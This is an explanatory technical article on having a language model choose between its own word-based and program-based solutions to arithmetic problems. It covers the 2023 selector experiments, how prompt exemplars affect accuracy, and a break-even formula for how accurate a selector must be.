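# Using a Language Model to Choose Between Its Own Solutions: How Reliable It Is and How Accurate It Must Be

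## What it means for a model to choose between its own solutions

Solution selection is a way to get better answers from a large language model, a program that produces text one small piece at a time. The model solves the same problem in two or more ways, and then a model reads the solutions in a separate call and picks one. It isn't given the correct answer, so it has only the problem and the solutions to go on. Much of the research uses arithmetic word problems, where a solution counts as right if its final number is correct.

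A *base method* is a way of solving a problem, and the stronger of two base methods is the one with the higher overall accuracy. A *candidate* is one complete solution, including its reasoning and answer. The *selector* is the model call that reads the candidates and picks one. Zhao, Xie and colleagues built a selector for two base methods in *Automatic Model Selection with Large Language Models for Reasoning* (2023). In one method the model reasons in ordinary language, and in the other it writes a program.

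### Reasoning in words and reasoning in code

Chain-of-thought prompting gets a model to write out its working before answering. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) illustrates it with a problem about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. When the example in the prompt contained only a question and its answer, the model answered 27. When the example also contained the working, the model wrote 23 − 20 = 3 and then 3 + 6 = 9, which is correct.

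Solved examples of this kind are called *few-shot exemplars*. They come before the new problem in the prompt, and the model continues the pattern without any change to its parameters. A chain-of-thought exemplar contains a question, the reasoning and the answer. Wei and colleagues used eight for most of their arithmetic tests. When three of the researchers separately wrote the reasoning for the same exemplars, accuracy varied with the writer, but every version did far better than exemplars without reasoning. Exemplars can also show a model how to choose between solutions. Each one then contains a problem, two candidate solutions and the correct choice.

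A model that writes out its reasoning, as in chain-of-thought, can still get the arithmetic wrong. In *PAL* (program-aided language models), Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) therefore had the model write its reasoning as a Python program and left the calculating to an interpreter, the ordinary software that runs Python. On GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, OpenAI's Codex got 72.0% right with programs and 65.6% with chain-of-thought. When they replaced one number in each question with a random integer of up to seven digits, accuracy fell to 61.2% with programs and 23.1% with chain-of-thought. They examined 25 questions in both versions, and in 16 of them the written reasoning was almost the same with large numbers as with small ones, so the main problem was the arithmetic.

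Those accuracies are out of date, since GPT-4 solved about 94% of GSM8K with either method by 2023. Later work has kept the division of labour. *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (2026) treats PAL as a starting point for work in which models write code to call vision software or control robots.

With either method, the solution also depends on how the model picks each next piece of text, or token. The model gives every possible token a score, and the scores become probabilities. *Greedy decoding* takes the most probable token every time, so repeated runs should give the same solution. Sampling draws a token at random in line with the probabilities, and a setting called *temperature* controls how much chance enters. If token *i* has score *z*ᵢ and the temperature is *T*, its probability is

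*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*).

As *T* approaches 0, the top token gets nearly all the probability, which is why people call greedy decoding "temperature 0". A higher *T* spreads the probability more evenly and gives more varied solutions. Zhao and colleagues used temperature 0 for the selector so that its picks would not depend on chance.

Some newer models don't let users change the temperature. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, Claude 5 Sonnet ignores any temperature the user sets. A user in *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, posted an error message from a GPT-5 model that accepts only the default value of 1. Anyone testing a selector on such a model has to allow for picks that change from run to run.

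### A problem on which the methods disagree

One question that Zhao and colleagues reproduce is about Gloria, who is choosing between a pair of boots and two pairs of high heels. Together, the heels cost $5 less than the boots. One pair of heels costs $33 and the other costs twice as much. How much do the boots cost?

ChatGPT's solution in words found that the second pair of heels cost $66 and the two pairs together cost $99. The two pairs cost $5 less than the boots, so the boots cost $104. Its program also reached 99 for the heels, but the next line was `boots = heels_total - 5`, and the interpreter returned 94. The interpreter did the arithmetic correctly, but the program subtracted the $5 instead of adding it, and an interpreter can't detect that kind of error.

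On another question, the program was right and the solution in words was wrong. The task was to find the difference in cost between repaving a 150-metre street and a 490-metre street at $194 a metre. The solution in words had the right plan but gave 194 × 490 as 94,860 instead of 95,060, so its answer was $65,760. The program returned $65,960.

Zhao and colleagues sorted 100 disagreements between programs and solutions in words by cause, 50 where the program was right and 50 where the solution in words was right. Programs did better at exact computation and at breaking a problem into parts. Solutions in words reflected the question's meaning more accurately and did better on problems that require working backwards from a known result. Each method tends to avoid some of the other's mistakes, so a selector can improve on either one by choosing between them.

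### The four possible outcomes

With two candidates, every question falls into one of four groups. The counts below are invented, for a test of 100 questions.

| Outcome | Questions | Result if the selector picks the first candidate | Result if it picks the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 70 | Right | Right |
| Both wrong | 12 | Wrong | Wrong |
| Only the first right | 10 | Right | Wrong |
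| Only the second right | 8 | Wrong | Right |

The first method alone scores 80 and the second 78. The selector's choice doesn't affect the score on 82 of the questions, because the two candidates are either both correct or both wrong. The other 18 are the *discordant questions*, on which exactly one candidate is correct. A selector that got all of them wrong would score 70, and one that got all of them right would score 88.

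*Selection accuracy* is the share of discordant questions on which the selector picks the correct candidate. Zhao and colleagues call it the success rate. A selector that picks correctly on 12 of the 18 discordant questions has a selection accuracy of 67% and a final score of 82. Counting the 70 questions that both methods solve as successes would greatly overstate its accuracy.

The first method is stronger here, so the 8 discordant questions that only the second method solves are *rescue questions*, where the selector can gain a point over the first method. The 10 that only the first method solves are *damage questions*, where a wrong pick loses a point. The *headroom* is the most that selection could add to the stronger method's score, here 88 − 80 = 8 points, one for each rescue question.

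Some pairs of answers disagree without being discordant, because both answers are wrong in different ways. A program can check whether two answers differ, so a system can save money by calling the selector only when they do. The selector can't help when both answers are wrong, but without an answer key, nobody can separate these pairs from the discordant ones.

### Voting, routing and merging

Voting also works on finished candidates, but it compares only their final answers. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, sampled many solutions to each problem from one model and kept the most common final answer, a method they called *self-consistency*. They reasoned that correct solutions reach the same answer even by different routes, while incorrect ones tend to reach different answers. With 40 samples per question, the accuracy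 of Google's PaLM model on GSM8K rose from 56.5% to 74.4%. If there are only two candidates, such as one from each of two methods, the vote is tied whenever their answers differ, which is the only case where a choice is needed.

Routing happens before any solution exists. *Harnessing Multiple Large Language Models* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) classifies methods of combining models by when they combine them, with routing first and selection last. A router is given only the question. For the boots problem, it would have to guess from the wording that a program was likely to get the relation backwards, whereas a selector is given the solution with the faulty subtraction. Routing saves money because the system generates only one solution and doesn't need a model to read candidates. A cascade falls between routing and selection. A cheap model answers first, and a rule uses its output to decide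 whether to call a stronger one.

These approaches can be combined. *Ensemble Routing for Prompt-Adaptive Cost-Aware LLM Inference* (2026) describes a router that may choose several models for a question, weighing the estimated chance of a correct result against the cost. All the chosen models answer, and a further step, which could be a vote or a selector, reduces their outputs to one.

In merging, which some papers call aggregation or synthesis, a model reads the candidates and writes a new answer. Because that answer may match none of the candidates, merging can succeed where every candidate is wrong and selection must fail. When it does, the model may have reused good steps from the bad solutions, or it may have solved the problem afresh. To test this, *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* (Farmanfarmaian, 2026) had a small model, Qwen3-4B, merge candidates for 60 competition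 mathematics problems and also solve each problem again without seeing any candidates.

When all four candidate solutions were wrong, the model reached the correct answer 15.5% of the time by merging them and 27.7% of the time by solving the problem from scratch, so reading the wrong solutions made it less accurate on balance. When at least two of the four were right, merging scored 88.7% and solving from scratch scored 59.7%. A plain vote scored 96.0% on the same sets, but the sample was too small to show that voting was more accurate than merging.

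That experiment used one small model that had not been trained to merge solutions. *The Majority is not always right* (2025) reports that a model trained to merge beat both majority voting and selection by a separate scoring model. However, *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) cites evidence that models asked to merge often just copy one of the candidates, and gives this as a reason to train models for selection alone.

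### Is checking easier than solving?

People have a model choose between its own solutions in the hope that it can recognise a correct solution more reliably than it can produce one. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of sudoku, where filling in the grid takes many trials but checking a full grid is trivial. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) extends the argument to chains of reasoning, where testing whether each given step follows is easier than finding a valid series of steps from the premises to the conclusion. Choosing between candidates seems easier still, since finding one definite error in one of them can be enough to decide.

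The advantage depends on the task. Wei's counterexample is the sum of two 900-digit numbers, where checking takes about as much work as adding. The street-repaving problem is a smaller example. A rough estimate can't distinguish 94,860 from 95,060, so a selector without an interpreter has to redo the multiplication and may make an error, as happened in the first solution. Wrong solutions can also look much like right ones. Wei and colleagues examined 50 chains of thought that had led an early model, LaMDA, to wrong answers, and judged 46% of them correct except for a minor mistake, such as a miscalculation or a missing step.

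A model that checks its own work may also repeat its mistake. If it took "five dollars less" the wrong way while solving, it may take it the same way while checking, and so judge the faulty program correct. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) studied 37 models on nine benchmarks, with models judging single solutions as correct or incorrect. Consistent with this concern, checking helped least when a model judged its own work. When a different model did the checking, it accepted more wrong answers the more the solver's solutions resembled its own. Checking helped more on mathematics and logic puzzles than on factual questions, where judging an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving it.

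These results weaken the case for self-selection but don't settle it, because Lu and colleagues' checkers checked one solution at a time, while a selector can compare two solutions with different answers. When one model has written both candidates, a discordant question is by definition one that the model solved correctly by one of its two methods, so the prompt already contains the right reading of the problem or the right sum. Only a test can show whether the model will choose the correct solution over the mistaken one.

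So anyone building a selector needs to know how often it picks the correct candidate on discordant questions, and how often it must do so to beat the stronger method alone. Being right half the time is not always enough. On the 100 invented questions, choosing at random would on average get 9 of the 18 discordant questions right and 79 right overall, one fewer than the first method alone.

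## Building a few-shot selector for two reasoning methods

Zhao and colleagues' selector requires no training. It combines an existing language model with a Python interpreter and a rule for comparing answers. In most of their experiments, the same model wrote both solutions and chose between them.

### The procedure

For each question, the system does the following:

1. It prompts the model for a solution in words and reads off the final answer.
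2. It prompts the model for a program and runs it to get a second answer.
3. It compares the two answers. If they match, it returns the shared answer and stops.
4. If they differ, it calls the model again with the question and both solutions, laid out as a multiple-choice item with options A and B.
5. The model names an option, usually with a brief explanation, and the system returns that solution's answer.
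6. If the model names neither option, the system picks one at random.

Converting both answers to numbers before comparing them avoids unnecessary calls to the selector. On the street-repaving problem, for example, the interpreter returned `65960.0`, which a raw text comparison would treat as different from 65,960.

The model very rarely failed to choose, so picking at random in those cases hardly affected the results. Someone who already knows which method is stronger could use that method's answer instead, since the stronger method is by definition right on more of the discordant questions.

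For Codex, ChatGPT and GPT-4, the selector's prompt contained the question, the whole solution in words with its answer, and the program's code, but not the number the program returned. Only the prompts for Llama 2, Meta's open model, included that number.

Leaving out the program's answer could matter. In the boots problem, the faulty program returns 94, which can't be right, because the heels cost 99 and the boots cost more than the heels. A selector that has only the code must spot the wrong subtraction or compute the result itself. Zhao's team didn't test the same model with and without the program's answer, so the size of the effect is unknown.

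### Making the exemplars

An exemplar for a selector needs a wrong solution next to a right one. Zhao and colleagues took exemplars from earlier papers and added an error by hand to one of the two solutions. One problem, about Olivia and her bagels, appears in several of their prompts with the error in different places. In the Codex prompt, the solution in words finds that the bagels cost $15 but then subtracts 5 from Olivia's money. In the ChatGPT prompt, the solution in words is correct, and the program adds where it should multiply.

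Here is the ChatGPT prompt, shortened and reworded:

> Below is a maths problem with two solutions, one in words and one as a Python program. Decide which of them answers the problem correctly.
>
> **Problem:** Olivia has $23 and buys five bagels at $3 each. How much does she have left?
>
> **(A)** Five bagels at $3 each cost 5 × 3 = 15 dollars. That leaves 23 − 15 = 8 dollars. The answer is 8.
>
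> **(B)** `money = 23`, `bagels = 5`, `price = 3`, `spent = bagels + price`, `result = money - spent`
>
> **Choice:** (A) is correct, because (B) adds the price to the number of bagels when it should multiply them.
>
> *[four more exemplars in the same form]*
>
> **Problem:** *[the new problem]*
>
> **(A)** *[its solution in words]*
>
> **(B)** *[its program]*
>
> **Choice:**

In the next exemplar, a man with 58 golf balls loses 23 and then 2 more. The solution in words adds the last 2 instead of subtracting them, so the correct choice is (B). Mixing the correct letters matters because a model that saw only exemplars answered (A) might repeat that letter.

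The arithmetic prompt had five exemplars for ChatGPT and GPT-4 and eight for Codex and Llama 2. Each model's prompt was the same for every arithmetic dataset, so the results don't depend on exemplars tailored to each dataset. Date problems had a separate prompt with six exemplars.

The prompts also differed between models. The Codex prompt listed the program solution as option A, and Codex gave no explanation in its main run, while the ChatGPT and GPT-4 prompts listed the solution in words first. The order of the options changed the results, so comparisons between the models are only approximate. The Llama 2 prompts also included a statement that only one solution was correct. This is false when both answers are wrong, but in that case the selected answer is wrong whichever option the model picks.

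In the ChatGPT format, the model writes its choice before its explanation, so the explanation can't influence the choice. The explanations in the exemplars can still help, because the model reads them before it chooses.

The planted errors cover only some of the mistakes a selector will encounter. In the paper's printed arithmetic exemplars, the faulty solution uses the wrong operation, overlooks a detail or answers a different question. For example, one program adds five computers to a server room once, although workers in the problem install five a day from Monday to Thursday. None of the printed exemplars contains a simple miscalculation like 194 × 490 = 94,860. A selector that learned to recognize errors from these exemplars might therefore check whether a solution uses the right operations but miss mistakes in the calculations.

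### Results in 2023

Zhao and colleagues tested the system on seven sets of arithmetic word problems and on Date Understanding, a task that involves working out a date from a description. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the stronger method alone and for the selector.

| Dataset | Codex | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5 → 74.7 | 80.8 → 82.6 | 94.6 → 95.6 |
| SVAMP | 79.6 → 82.2 | 83.0 → 84.3 | 92.2 → 93.7 |
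| ASDiv | 80.2 → 81.6 | 89.3 → 89.4 | 92.7 → 93.5 |
| SingleOP | 95.4 → 96.3 | 94.8 → 94.8 | 97.2 → 97.3 |
| SingleEQ | 96.5 → 96.9 | 97.6 → 97.8 | 98.8 → 98.6 |
| AddSub | 91.9 → 91.6 | 90.4 → 90.6 | 94.9 → 95.7 |
| MultiArith | 99.7 → 99.7 | 98.7 → 98.7 | 98.5 → 99.0 |
| Date Understanding | 77.5 → 79.4 | 69.1 → 70.2 | 90.0 → 90.5 |

The selector beat the stronger method in 19 of the 24 comparisons, tied in three and lost in two. Many of the differences are tiny. On GSM8K, which has 1,319 test questions, a gain of 0.1 points would be one or two more correct answers. The actual gains there were about 42 more correct answers for Codex, 24 for ChatGPT and 13 for GPT-4. The main evidence for the method is therefore that all three models gained at least half a point on GSM8K, SVAMP and Date Understanding, and that losses were rare and small.

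Beating the stronger method is also a demanding standard, because the stronger method varied by model. Codex did better with programs on every dataset except ASDiv, while ChatGPT did better with words on every dataset except SingleEQ. With GPT-4, each method was ahead on four datasets. Without labelled questions to test on, a user wouldn't have known which method to prefer.

Choosing between the two methods could improve accuracy even when one was much weaker. On Date Understanding, Codex got 64.5% right when reasoning in words and 77.5% when writing programs, and the selector reached 79.4%.

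The researchers tested Llama 2 on 600 GSM8K questions, using the base versions of the model to write the solutions and the chat versions to choose between them. The 7-billion-parameter model got 15.0% right with words and 13.7% with programs. Selection raised this to 16.2%, or 16.8% when the 13-billion-parameter model chose. When the larger model both wrote the solutions and chose between them, the scores were 29.0% with words, 33.3% with programs and 35.3% with selection. Each gain amounts to between 7 and 12 questions, which is weak evidence on its own, but selection beat the better single method in all three cases.

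### Where the two methods fail

Zhao and colleagues sorted 100 disagreements by cause. The problems came from GSM8K, and ChatGPT wrote both solutions to each. The repaving problem is an example of a computation failure, and the boots problem is an example of a failure of understanding. Other solutions failed at breaking a problem into parts or at working backwards. The remaining cases included ambiguous questions.

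In one problem, Kim cleans the homes of eight clients for a total of $92 a week, and each home needs two $2 bottles of bleach and one $5 pack of cloths. The solution in words is an example of poor decomposition. It multiplied the eight clients by five, called the result 40 packs of cloths, then multiplied by the $5 price again and ended with a loss of $140. The program worked out the cost per client, multiplied it by eight and got the correct profit of $20. Named variables such as `cloths_cost` probably helped keep the price separate from the quantity.

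Programs had trouble with problems that start from a known result. In one problem, Seth is twice as old as Brooke, and in two years their ages will add up to 28. The solution in words called Brooke's age *x*, wrote 3*x* + 4 = 28, and found that Brooke is 8 and Seth is 16. The program treated "twice as old" as a fixed difference of four years and returned 14. A program that calculates line by line needs a value for each variable, but this problem doesn't give either age.

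The researchers took equal numbers of failures from each method, so the sample can't show how often each method wins. It also comes from one model that nobody would now choose for the job. But it does suggest that a builder should include exemplars with a miscalculation, a confused quantity, a reversed relation and a badly handled unknown, because these would match the real failures better than swapped plus signs would. Repeating the exercise with a new model, on a few dozen problems where the two methods disagree, would show which errors that model still makes.

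### Do newer models need exemplars?

These models and benchmarks are now outdated. The experiments ran from February to September 2023, and even then GPT-4 scored at least 90% on all seven arithmetic sets with either method, which left little to improve. The procedure still works with any model that can write words and code, but the case for exemplars is weaker. According to most of the recent evidence, strong models gain little from them.

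Some of that evidence is about solving problems. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared prompts with exemplars to *zero-shot* prompts, which contain only instructions. With scoring errors corrected, strong models such as Qwen2.5 did as well or better without exemplars in nearly every setting. Exemplars had at first seemed to help on GSM8K because the standard scoring software took the last number in the output as the answer, and so misread the boxed answers that models often gave without exemplars. Replacing half the text of the exemplars with placeholders usually made little difference, which suggests that the models made little use of them. Llama 2 7B and other old or very small models still benefited, so exemplars may well have helped the selectors of 2023.

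Exemplars can lower the accuracy of reasoning models, which are trained to reason at length before answering. In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) retrieved the most relevant worked examples for each test question from a collection of 114,000. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, one example lowered accuracy by roughly 6–16%, and three examples lowered it by as much as 35%. The models tended to copy steps from problems that only looked similar. In one case, after seeing an example about arranging the digits 1 to 8 into two numbers, a model reused its equal split on a question about divisibility by 22, where it didn't apply.

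Ge, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough*, found the opposite with a similar family of models. On AIME 2024, a 32-billion-parameter model scored 10.0% without exemplars, 56.7% with one and 43.3% with five. The 10.0% score looks faulty, though, because the model interrupted itself with phrases such as "wait" an average of 414 times per problem and scored far below an 8-billion-parameter relative, which got 36.7%. That smaller model had a different prompt template, and exemplars lowered its score to 23.3%. The larger model's gains may therefore come from exemplars compensating for a bad template.

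Fewer studies have tested exemplars for choosing between solutions than for solving problems. The closest match is *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), which tested small Qwen 3 models on picking the better of two responses from RewardBench, a benchmark in which the better response is known. The models saw every pair in both orders. The table gives the 4-billion-parameter model's results on the benchmark's reasoning questions, with computation relative to the plain prompt.

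| Prompt | Accuracy | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 77.1% | 1.0 |
| 3 exemplars | 80.7% | 3.9 |
| 5 exemplars | 79.7% | 6.2 |
| 7 exemplars | 79.2% | 8.7 |
| Written marking criteria | 78.5% | 1.3 |
| Reference answer from a stronger model | 85.7% | 1.6 |
| Thinking before the verdict | 96.1% | 2.5 |

Three exemplars added 3.6 points, and further exemplars took more computation and helped less. Letting the model think first added 19 points and took less computation than three exemplars. For the two smaller models, exemplars changed accuracy on reasoning questions by about two points at most, while thinking added about 20. The gap was smaller across all four categories of the benchmark, where seven exemplars added 4.5 points for the 4-billion-parameter model and thinking added 10.5. Jayarao and colleagues added exemplars only to models that weren't thinking, so their study doesn't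 measure what exemplars add when a model also thinks.

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) did test that combination. GPT-5 read two research ideas and predicted which would score better on a benchmark. Adding three exemplars changed its accuracy from 57.7% to 57.9% at low reasoning effort, from 59.6% to 59.0% at medium and from 61.1% to 60.4% at high. With 869 test pairs, these changes are too small to mean much. The task also differs from choosing between solutions, because an idea that will do badly needn't contain a mistake that a reader could find.

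A third comparison, in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026), had ten recent reasoning models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, judge whether answers to 600 very hard questions were correct. Prompts with more examples and more detailed instructions rarely changed accuracy, which averaged 96.5%, but detailed prompts lowered the share of errors that came from accepting a wrong answer by 28.9 percentage points. The judges were given the true answer, so their task was much easier than a selector's. The researchers also took the correct label from the judges' own votes wherever at least 90% of the judge designs agreed, which makes differences in accuracy harder to see.

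No study here repeats the 2023 experiment on a current model with and without exemplars in the selector, but the indirect evidence favours starting without them. A builder using a reasoning model can write clear instructions, measure selection accuracy, and add exemplars only if they improve accuracy on the same questions. Exemplars are more likely to be worth trying with a small model that doesn't reason before answering.

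The recent *GenSelect* prompt, which *Population-Evolve* (2025) reproduces, already works this way. It contains a problem and several numbered solutions, with instructions to analyse them systematically and give the number of the best one. It has no exemplars. It also includes instructions to compare viable solutions for efficiency, clarity and sophistication. A builder who cares only about the final answer should probably leave those criteria out, since an elegant solution can still be wrong.

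### What to show the selector

The 2023 prompts showed the program as bare code, but later evidence suggests including its comments and the rest of the response. *CodeJudgeBench* (2025) tested models that judge solutions to programming tasks. The judges did better on average with the full response than with the code alone, and much worse when the researchers stripped the comments out of the code. Comments state what each line is meant to do, so the judge can check the line against them. In the boots program, a comment such as "the boots cost $5 more than the heels" above a line that subtracts 5 would expose the error.

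The same reasoning supports including the program's result. It adds a few tokens, but the selector doesn't have to work out the code's output itself. The system already has the result because it compared the two answers to find that they differed. However, a selector might trust the result simply because a computer produced it, even though the interpreter guarantees only the arithmetic. A short test with and without the result would show whether including it helps a particular model.

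### How many exemplars

If exemplars help, the best number depends on the model. *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026) measured five models with F1, a score between 0 and 1. Two exemplars raised Llama 3.1 8B's score by 0.34 and lowered the larger Llama 3.3 70B's by 0.27, though the larger model partly recovered when given more exemplars. Llama 4 Scout did worse with any number of exemplars, and the other two models barely changed. A number taken from the 2023 paper, or from a test on another model, is therefore little better than a guess.

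How much exemplars help also depends on the task. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026), recent commercial models had to continue a pattern whose hidden layout they could only infer from the prompt, with reasoning switched off or set low. Exemplars helped greatly, and GPT-6.1-Terra passed 80% accuracy with 32 of them. Exemplars are useful when they carry information that the instructions lack. A selector has less to learn from them because its task, picking the solution with the correct answer, is easy to state in a sentence. They may still help when a domain has unusual conventions, such as a rounding rule that decides which of two answers counts as right.

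Exemplars for a selector are also long. Each contains a problem and two full solutions, so using seven increased the computation almost ninefold in the Qwen 3 experiment. Even three exemplars may be impractical for competition problems, where one solution can be pages long.

### Whether to ask for reasoning first

Zhao and colleagues asked for a choice and then an explanation, which takes little compute and gives an answer that a program can read easily. The Qwen 3 results strongly support asking for the explanation first. In their study of checkers, Lu and colleagues also had the models reason before giving a verdict, because earlier work had found this more stable than multiple-choice formats.

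Reasoning helps some judges more than others. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) measured how consistent judges were when they gave a verdict without explaining it first. On easy pairs, most became less consistent. On hard pairs, weaker models became much less consistent, but some of the best models were as consistent as before or slightly more so. These results don't show how accurate the judges were, because a judge can be consistently wrong.

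Whether a selector reasons at all may matter more than how much it reasons. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that low reasoning effort did as well as medium effort, but their task, comparing an answer with a known solution, takes few steps. In the comparison of research ideas, GPT-5 scored 3.5 points higher at high effort than at low effort. A selector that must redo a long multiplication or trace a program has more steps to work through, so it is more likely to need higher effort. If a model doesn't reason by default, the prompt can ask it to check both solutions line by line and then give its choice as a single letter on the last line.

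## How accurate the selector must be

A selector beats the stronger method when it gains more on rescue questions than it loses on damage questions. Anyone with a set of questions and their correct answers can count both kinds, and the counts determine how accurate the selector must be.

### The gain over the stronger method

Let *a* be the share of all questions that are damage questions, *b* the share that are rescue questions, and *S* the selection accuracy. Let *c* be the share that both methods solve. The stronger method solves those and the damage questions, so its accuracy is *c* + *a*. The selector also gets every question that both methods solve, since it can't go wrong there, and it gets a share *S* of the discordant questions. Its accuracy is *c* + *S*(*a* + *b*). Subtracting one from the other gives

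gain = *S*(*a* + *b*) − *a*.

In the invented test of 100 questions, *a* was 10% and *b* was 8%, so 12 correct picks out of 18 gained 12 − 10 = 2 points.

The gain is zero when *S* equals *a*/(*a* + *b*), the break-even accuracy. In the invented test it is 10/18, or 56%. The break-even accuracy can't be below one half, because the stronger method by definition has at least as many damage questions as rescue questions.

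A selector that ignored the candidates and always returned the stronger method's answer would be right on every damage question and wrong on every rescue question. Its selection accuracy would be *a*/(*a* + *b*), and it would gain nothing over the stronger method. A seemingly good selection accuracy may therefore be no better than that of this fixed rule, which scores 80% if four out of five discordant questions are damage questions.

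The same formula can be written as

*a*/(*a* + *b*) = ½ + (*a* − *b*) / 2(*a* + *b*).

Here *a* − *b* is the gap between the two methods' overall accuracies, and *a* + *b* is the share of discordant questions. The break-even accuracy rises as the gap widens and falls as the share of discordant questions grows. The table gives its value for a few combinations.

| Gap between the methods | 10% of questions discordant | 20% discordant | 30% discordant |
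|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 points | 60% | 55% | 53% |
| 5 points | 75% | 63% | 58% |
| 10 points | 100% | 75% | 67% |

In the bottom-left case, every discordant question is a damage question. The weaker method solves no question that the stronger one misses, so even a perfect selector can only match the stronger method.

Above break-even, each further point of selection accuracy adds (*a* + *b*)/100 points of final accuracy, or 0.18 points when 18% of questions are discordant. A gain of *G* points requires a selection accuracy of (*a* + *G*)/(*a* + *b*). Gaining 5 points in the invented test would take 15 correct picks out of 18, or 83%.

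*Quantifying Diversity of Thought* (Ali, 2026) develops a similar law of rescue and damage for weighted votes between two models.

### Codex in the 2023 experiments

Zhao and colleagues report *b*, the difference between a perfect selector's accuracy and the stronger method's, for every model and dataset. They don't report *a*, but readers can calculate it by adding *b* to the difference between the two methods' published accuracies.

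On GSM8K, for example, Codex solved 71.5% of the questions with programs and 64.4% with words, a gap of 7.1 points. The headroom was 10 points, so *a* was 17.1% and the break-even accuracy was 17.1/27.1, or about 63%. Codex picked correctly on 74.8% of the discordant questions. The formula gives a gain of 0.748 × 27.1 − 17.1 = 3.2 points, which matches the reported gain.

The next table repeats the calculation for all eight datasets. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

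| Codex | Damage (*a*) | Rescue (*b*) | Break-even | Selection accuracy | Calculated gain | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 17.1 | 10.0 | 63.1 | 74.8 | +3.2 | +3.2 |
| SVAMP | 10.1 | 8.1 | 55.5 | 72.5 | +3.1 | +2.6 |
| ASDiv | 7.6 | 6.5 | 53.9 | 63.7 | +1.4 | +1.4 |
| SingleOP | 4.3 | 1.6 | 72.9 | 87.9 | +0.9 | +0.9 |
| SingleEQ | 3.9 | 0.9 | 81.3 | 88.0 | +0.3 | +0.4 |
| AddSub | 5.5 | 2.0 | 73.3 | 70.0 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
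| MultiArith | 4.3 | 0.3 | 93.5 | 92.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Date Understanding | 17.6 | 4.6 | 79.3 | 87.8 | +1.9 | +1.9 |

Seven of the eight calculated gains are within a tenth of a point of the reported ones. The exception is SVAMP, where the reported gain is half a point lower than it should be.

Selection accuracy alone is a poor predictor of how much selection helps. Codex chose correctly more often on the date questions (87.8%) than on GSM8K (74.8%), but gained less. On the date questions, programs were 13 points more accurate than words, so the selector had to be right about 79% of the time to match programs alone, and a perfect selector could have added only 4.6 points. On MultiArith, Codex chose correctly on 92.9% of the discordant questions but gained nothing, because programs already solved 99.7% of the dataset. On ASDiv, a much less accurate selector gained 1.4 points, because the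 two methods were almost equally accurate and often failed on different questions.

On AddSub, one of the two cases in which selection lost to the stronger method, the selector was below break-even. The dataset has 395 questions, so the percentages correspond to about 22 damage questions and 8 rescue questions. A selection accuracy of 70% means 21 correct picks out of these 30, one short of the 22 needed to break even. That one question accounts for the drop from 91.9% to 91.6%.

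The other loss was with GPT-4 on SingleEQ, where selection accuracy was 69.2% and break-even accuracy was about 79%. The score fell from 98.8% to 98.6%, which is also a loss of one question, out of 508. The formula predicts both losses, but with so few discordant questions, a single pick can determine whether the score rises or falls, so these results are not evidence that selection does harm on such problems.

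### Where the published figures don't fit

The figures for GPT-4 and ChatGPT are less tidy.

| GPT-4 | Damage (*a*) | Rescue (*b*) | Break-even | Selection accuracy | Calculated gain | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 3.1 | 2.5 | 55.4 | 72.6 | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| SVAMP | 3.9 | 3.6 | 52.0 | 68.7 | +1.3 | +1.5 |
| ASDiv | 4.7 | 2.2 | 68.1 | 64.2 | −0.3 | +0.8 |
| SingleOP | 4.4 | 2.4 | 64.7 | 57.0 | −0.5 | +0.1 |
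| SingleEQ | 2.2 | 0.6 | 78.6 | 69.2 | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| AddSub | 2.3 | 1.3 | 63.9 | 85.7 | +0.8 | +0.8 |
| MultiArith | 1.0 | 0.5 | 66.7 | 100.0 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Date Understanding | 3.0 | 1.1 | 73.2 | 86.7 | +0.6 | +0.5 |

| ChatGPT | Damage (*a*) | Rescue (*b*) | Break-even | Selection accuracy | Calculated gain | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 10.2 | 8.6 | 54.3 | 60.4 | +1.2 | +1.8 |
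| SVAMP | 8.7 | 6.0 | 59.2 | 66.4 | +1.1 | +1.3 |
| ASDiv | 9.7 | 3.4 | 74.0 | 69.8 | −0.6 | +0.1 |
| SingleOP | 6.5 | 2.4 | 73.0 | 58.0 | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| SingleEQ | 1.6 | 1.4 | 53.3 | 57.1 | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| AddSub | 3.5 | 2.5 | 58.3 | 60.9 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| MultiArith | 3.0 | 0.6 | 83.3 | 75.0 | −0.3 | 0.0 |
| Date Understanding | 10.6 | 9.8 | 52.0 | 53.6 | +0.3 | +1.1 |

Two of the gains reported here differ from those Zhao and colleagues print beside their selection accuracies. They print +1.8 for GPT-4 on SVAMP and +0.4 for ChatGPT on SingleEQ, which match the gains over solutions in words, the weaker method in both cases. The gains used here, +1.5 and +0.2, are over the stronger method and come from their accuracy table.

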